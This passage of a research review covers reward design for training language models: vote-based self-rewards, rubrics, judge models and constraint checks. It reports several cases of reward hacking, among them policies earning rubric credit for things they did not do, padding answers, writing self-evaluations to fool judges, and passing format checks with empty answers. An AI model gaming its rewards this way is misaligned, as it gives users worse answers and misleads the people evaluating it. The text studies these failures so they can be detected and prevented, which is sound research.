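Similar updates also led to unequal results. After 20 steps of training with votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from reference answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for reference answers. Training with votes had mostly made single responses agree with answers the model already favoured. It also corrected some errors. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the model's vote was initially wrong, 13 became right, about three times as many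 as resampling alone would explain.

The runs were too short to show the later collapse, but over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A larger batch can't remove an error that has the same direction for all questions, like the one in Ding's model.

### Early stopping, frozen votes and a few known answers

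Shafayat and colleagues argue that developers can keep the early gains by stopping training before the collapse. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used it to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its peak at the chosen stopping point. This method needs far fewer known answers than RLVR, but it avoids the collapse only by ending training, so the policy can't keep improving.

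Fixing the answer key before training removes the incentive to give every question the same answer. The team took the model's majority vote on each question before training began and used those stored answers throughout. A model that repeats one answer then scores badly, because the stored answers differ. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, and accuracy was similar. The model can still learn mistakes in the stored answers.

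Evidence on how much frozen votes slow learning is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy but produced much less of the update that reference answers would have given. Shao and colleagues' 27.1-point gain also came from frozen votes, but on the model that gained 21.4 points from random rewards. Frozen votes may therefore make learning slower but more stable. No experiment here compares frozen and current-policy votes over a long run on a model that doesn't also improve with random rewards.

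Training on easier questions also delayed collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept a third of the DAPO questions, choosing either those the untrained model most often got right or those on which its solutions agreed most often. Both selections avoided reward hacking for three passes, or about 1,100 steps at the usual batch size, and performed about as well as training with reference answers on the full set. Selecting by agreement needs no answer key, but it leaves out the hard questions, for which a developer is least likely to have answers.

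A developer could also mix a few questions with known answers into training, which Shafayat and colleagues leave for future work. Shao and colleagues cite a result in which one labelled example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, but this isn't good evidence because random rewards can account for too much of the gain on that model. Experiments with other imperfect rewards are more informative. Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to stabilize training with Cheng and colleagues' process reward model, while Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect check on half the training steps to prevent collapse. The share of known answers needed to stabilize voting could fall inside or outside that range, because the policy's votes change as it learns, whereas those reward models and verifiers stayed fixed.

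## Tasks that have no reference answer

An answer key or a majority vote can grade a response only if different solutions can reach the same final answer. Many requests to language models have no such answer. Two good letters of complaint may not share a sentence, and good advice depends on facts, tone and what the adviser leaves out. When the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its K2 model, it gave mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing a research report as a task without them.

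When a request is harmful, the developer knows that the model should refuse, but matching text is a poor way to recognize a refusal, because a response can begin with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions. A model that refused every request would also pass such a check.

Judgements about research ideas can be checked against acceptance and citations, but these are imperfect measures and arrive late. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced papers to anonymous summaries of their question, method and planned experiments. They then paired accepted conference submissions with rejected ones, and widely cited papers with similar papers that had at most half as many citations per day. Among 23 existing judges, the best on acceptance picked the accepted idea 62.8% of the time, and the best on citations picked the more cited idea 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for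 guessing.

Eight general-purpose reward models agreed with two experts on only 8% to 41% of 50 pairs in which a person had written one idea and a language model the other. This is worse than guessing, so the models must have consistently rewarded something the experts didn't value. Xin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 19,670 pairs, including pairs based on past reviews and citations, and it reached 67.8% on acceptance and 72.4% on citations. They used it to select among finished ideas, which gives a policy no chance to learn the reward model's weaknesses.

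### How far skill in mathematics and code carries over

A policy trained only on checkable questions gets no reward for qualities that the check does not measure. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, and the model's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was often hard to read. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding accuracy.

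The intermediate models in *DeepSeek-R1* are some of the best evidence on what carries over to tasks without reference answers. In the table, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 models to judge responses to general prompts.

| Model and its latest training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
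| R1-Zero: rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1: fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3: fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1: reinforcement learning on both | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero had never learned to hold a conversation, so its low scores on the last three tests don't show that training on reasoning damaged its general abilities. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 gives better evidence. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but it raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 5.7, left IFEval almost unchanged and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, rose from 74.1% to 83.8% in the same step. The reasoning skill therefore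 seems to carry over much more to other questions with known answers than to open-ended requests.

These results come from one model family, and no run separates the effect of mathematics from that of code. But they agree with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics alone barely improved general instruction-following.

### DeepSeek's helpfulness and safety rewards

For tasks with no reference answer, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of which came from reasoning questions. It trained the safety model on 106,000 labelled examples rather than on comparisons.

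The helpfulness model scores only the final summary after the reasoning, which keeps its scores from interfering with the policy's reasoning. The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning, because the reasoning can contain harmful material even when the summary doesn't. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the matching model supplies the reward. Mathematics, code and logic keep their rule-based rewards throughout.

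DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, to avoid reward hacking. In its example of a run with reward hacking, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. These results resemble Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, except that performance fell on a task the reward model had not been trained to judge.

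During the last stage, scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.7 on AIME. Some of the gain on the chat tests may reflect similar judging in training and testing. DeepSeek created its preference pairs with Arena-Hard's judging prompt format, so the training reward and the test both favoured answers that a language model rates highly when given similar instructions.

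Safety improved less clearly. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and used a separate risk control system to raise it. For tasks without a reliable reward, the company used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It said that scaling up further was an open problem.

### Rubrics as lists of checks

A rubric divides one broad judgement into smaller ones. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of criteria with weights, and a language model decides whether the response meets each one. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the criterion applies to the response and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

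$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Negative weights mark things the response should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for naming likely causes, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor, with a weight of −4 on recommending an unsafe dose. A response that names the causes and warning signs and recommends no unsafe dose, but doesn't mention doctors, scores $(5+3+4)/14$, or 0.86. Adding a sentence on when to see a doctor raises the score to 1. A false statement about something the rubric doesn't cover doesn't lower the score.

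In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how policies exploit rubric-based rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier that applied the rubrics. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

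With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credit that was for things the policy hadn't done rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini on medical questions to about the same extent.

The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the verifier gave credit when the response met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response implied but never stated, or did not support as required. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

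### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better verifier can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B and compared it to the model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

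On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because a rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might be misleading or bloated. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%.

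These figures are correlations, and the team didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. Each setting had only one training run, and models rather than people made the overall comparisons. Still, the reversal is hard to attribute to a weak judge, since the same models produced both verdicts.

The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose until almost the end of training, so it didn't indicate when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

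Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to observe when a policy begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each step. This makes any one criterion a less reliable target, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

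Letting the policy write its own rubric creates another opportunity for reward hacking. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that the policy could write a few trivial criteria and then meet them all. The paper's method therefore also rewards the policy for meeting a rubric from an outside data set.

### Judges that learn from known answers

Researchers can also use known answers to train the judge instead of the policy, and the judge might then apply what it has learned to questions without answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains such a judge, a language model that reads two responses, reasons at length, and names the better one. It is trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for picking the response marked as better and −1 otherwise.

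For questions with reference answers, smaller models wrote several solutions, and a rule-based verifier picked a right one and a wrong one to form a pair. For general prompts, the pairs came from existing preference data or from GPT-4o's judgements. About 180,000 of the 420,000 pairs collected were marked against reference answers, but such pairs made up only an eighth of the mix that trained the 32-billion-parameter judge. The mix listed for the 7-billion-parameter judge contains none of them.

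Even so, the smaller judge did well on mathematics. When choosing among 32 candidate solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters. The larger judge reached 89.8%. Much of this ability probably came from the starting models, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so known answers had shaped the judges before they were trained to judge.

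The experiments also compared these judges with versions trained on the same data that gave a verdict without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences.

| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, verdict only | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 |
| 7B, reasons first | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| 32B, verdict only | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
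| 32B, reasons first | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 |

Reasoning before giving a verdict improved the judge's accuracy on reasoning questions by 7 to 11 points, but on chat and safety it made little difference or lowered accuracy. So a judge's skill at checking solutions transfers to matters of taste and safety about as poorly as a policy's skill at writing solutions does. On Xin and colleagues' research ideas, the 7-billion-parameter judge was close to chance, at 51.9% for acceptance and 46.1% for citations.

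The larger judge also worked as a source of rewards. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each question, and the judge compared each response with four others. GRPO used the resulting Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players, as rewards. The policy's accuracy on science and general exam questions rose steadily, although training used no answer key. The experiment shows that the judge can replace the key for questions with known answers, but it doesn't show that the judge can grade advice or writing.

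On Arena-Hard, which tests general requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3 before training, 55.4 after DPO on pairs marked by the larger judge, and 51.9 after DPO on pairs marked by GPT-4o. The confidence intervals of the last two scores overlap, so most of the gain came from training on preferences, regardless of which judge marked them.

A judge can also pick the right winner for the wrong reason, just as a policy can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, argue that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts learns to rely on length or formatting and then invents plausible criteria to justify the choice. Their judge must first list the differences between the two responses and separate those that matter from those that don't. Its reward is

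$$R=R_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)}s_{ij},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the right winner and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the number of points in a reference analysis, and $s_{ij}$ measures how well a claim by the judge matches one of those points. If the reference analysis has four points and the judge matches two fully and one by half, a right verdict earns 0.625. Each claim can match only one point, and claims beyond the first $K$ don't count, so the judge gains nothing from vague statements or long lists.

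This eight-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.1% on two benchmarks of response pairs, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o. A 397-billion-parameter model wrote the reference analyses, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the recorded preferences. The method therefore uses a larger model's account of what matters in place of the missing reference answers.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI used the model being trained as its own judge. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes several responses to a general prompt, then acts as critic and ranks them through pairwise comparisons. Moonshot fine-tuned the critic on preference data before reinforcement learning.

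The critic applies three sets of rubrics. The core set covers clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. The second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids opening praise for the user or the question and any statement explaining why the response is good. Mahmoud and colleagues cite another project in which policies wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge. Human annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

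Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate by continually updating it on the policy's responses to questions with verifiable rewards. This training is meant to improve the critic's judgement of writing and advice too. That is plausible, but evidence from Reward Reasoning Models suggests the benefit may be largest on questions that have answers. Self-judging could also drift on writing and advice, as it does on questions with answers, and the updates correct the critic only on tasks that a program or an answer key can grade.

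The finished model did well with people as well as with automatic judges. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses, from more than 3,000 votes. This ranking reflects the whole training process, so it can't show how much the self-critique contributed.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics discourage hedging and reward direct, decisive answers, so the model may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous. A 0-or-1 reward for right answers also encourages confident guesses, but open-ended questions have no answer key to show when a confident answer is wrong.

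### Instruction following, where a program can check half the task

For some requests, a program can check only part of the answer. If a user asks for an explanation of a scientific idea in exactly 100 words, a program can check the length but not whether the text explains the idea.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used a program to check whether responses met the constraints in IFBench, a test of instruction-following, and separately had language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

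Among recent frontier models, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models compared, the version after RLVR met more constraints than the version after DPO but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered many tasks, so these comparisons don't prove that the constraint reward made the answers worse.

Yoon and colleagues provide stronger evidence from controlled training. They trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. When the program's check was the only reward, the average share of test prompts that passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training.

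Bayes' rule shows what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the reward does not measure. A row of five numbers scores high on the first factor and very low on the second.

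Simply rewarding the second factor led to repetitive text, as rewarding low entropy does in self-judged training. The correction, called CALIF, instead rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one without. The average log-probabilities per token of these two responses, both calculated for the request alone, set the lower limit $\ell_0$ and the upper limit $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, a new response with average log-probability $\ell$ and constraint score $v$ (the share of constraints it meets) earns

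$$R=\begin{cases}v, & \ell<\ell_0,\\ v+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[v>0], & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0, & \ell>\ell_1,\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf 1[v>0]$ is 1 if the response meets at least one constraint and 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose the limits are −1.8 and −0.9. A response that meets every constraint earns 1.1 if its average log-probability is −1.4, 1 if it is −6, and nothing if it is −0.5.

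Even a small bonus can matter because GRPO measures rewards relative to the group. If all eight responses meet every constraint and four of them earn the bonus, dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of 1 and the others −1. This may be why CALIF preserved quality with every value of $\alpha$ that the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

The table shows how each part of the design affected Qwen3-1.7B.

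| Reward in training | Prompts passing the check | Quality, 1–10 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| The same, with a KL penalty 50 times as strong | 23.0% | 3.98 | – |
| Check plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
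| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger KL penalty protected quality only by preventing almost all learning. CALIF did better, but it also lost much of the improvement on constraints. Across the five configurations, it kept average quality at 4.59 and raised the share of prompts that passed to 34.6%, an increase of a little over two-fifths of the gain from the check alone.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to three benchmarks that use rubrics to grade a wider range of instructions. Models trained with the constraint check alone beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with CALIF did in 40. Practice on the checkable part of a task can therefore make a model worse at the whole task unless the reward also protects the part a program can't check.

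CALIF treats the original model's responses as the standard, so it depends on that model already answering the request well. It can preserve quality but doesn't reward improvements in it, as a judge can. When the team replaced the likelihood bonus with one based on scores from a 30-billion-parameter judge, quality on IFBench was higher than with CALIF for both models tested (5.43 against 5.23 and 5.32 against 4.95). However, the judge used the same grading instructions as the test, and CALIF did better on most of the other measures.
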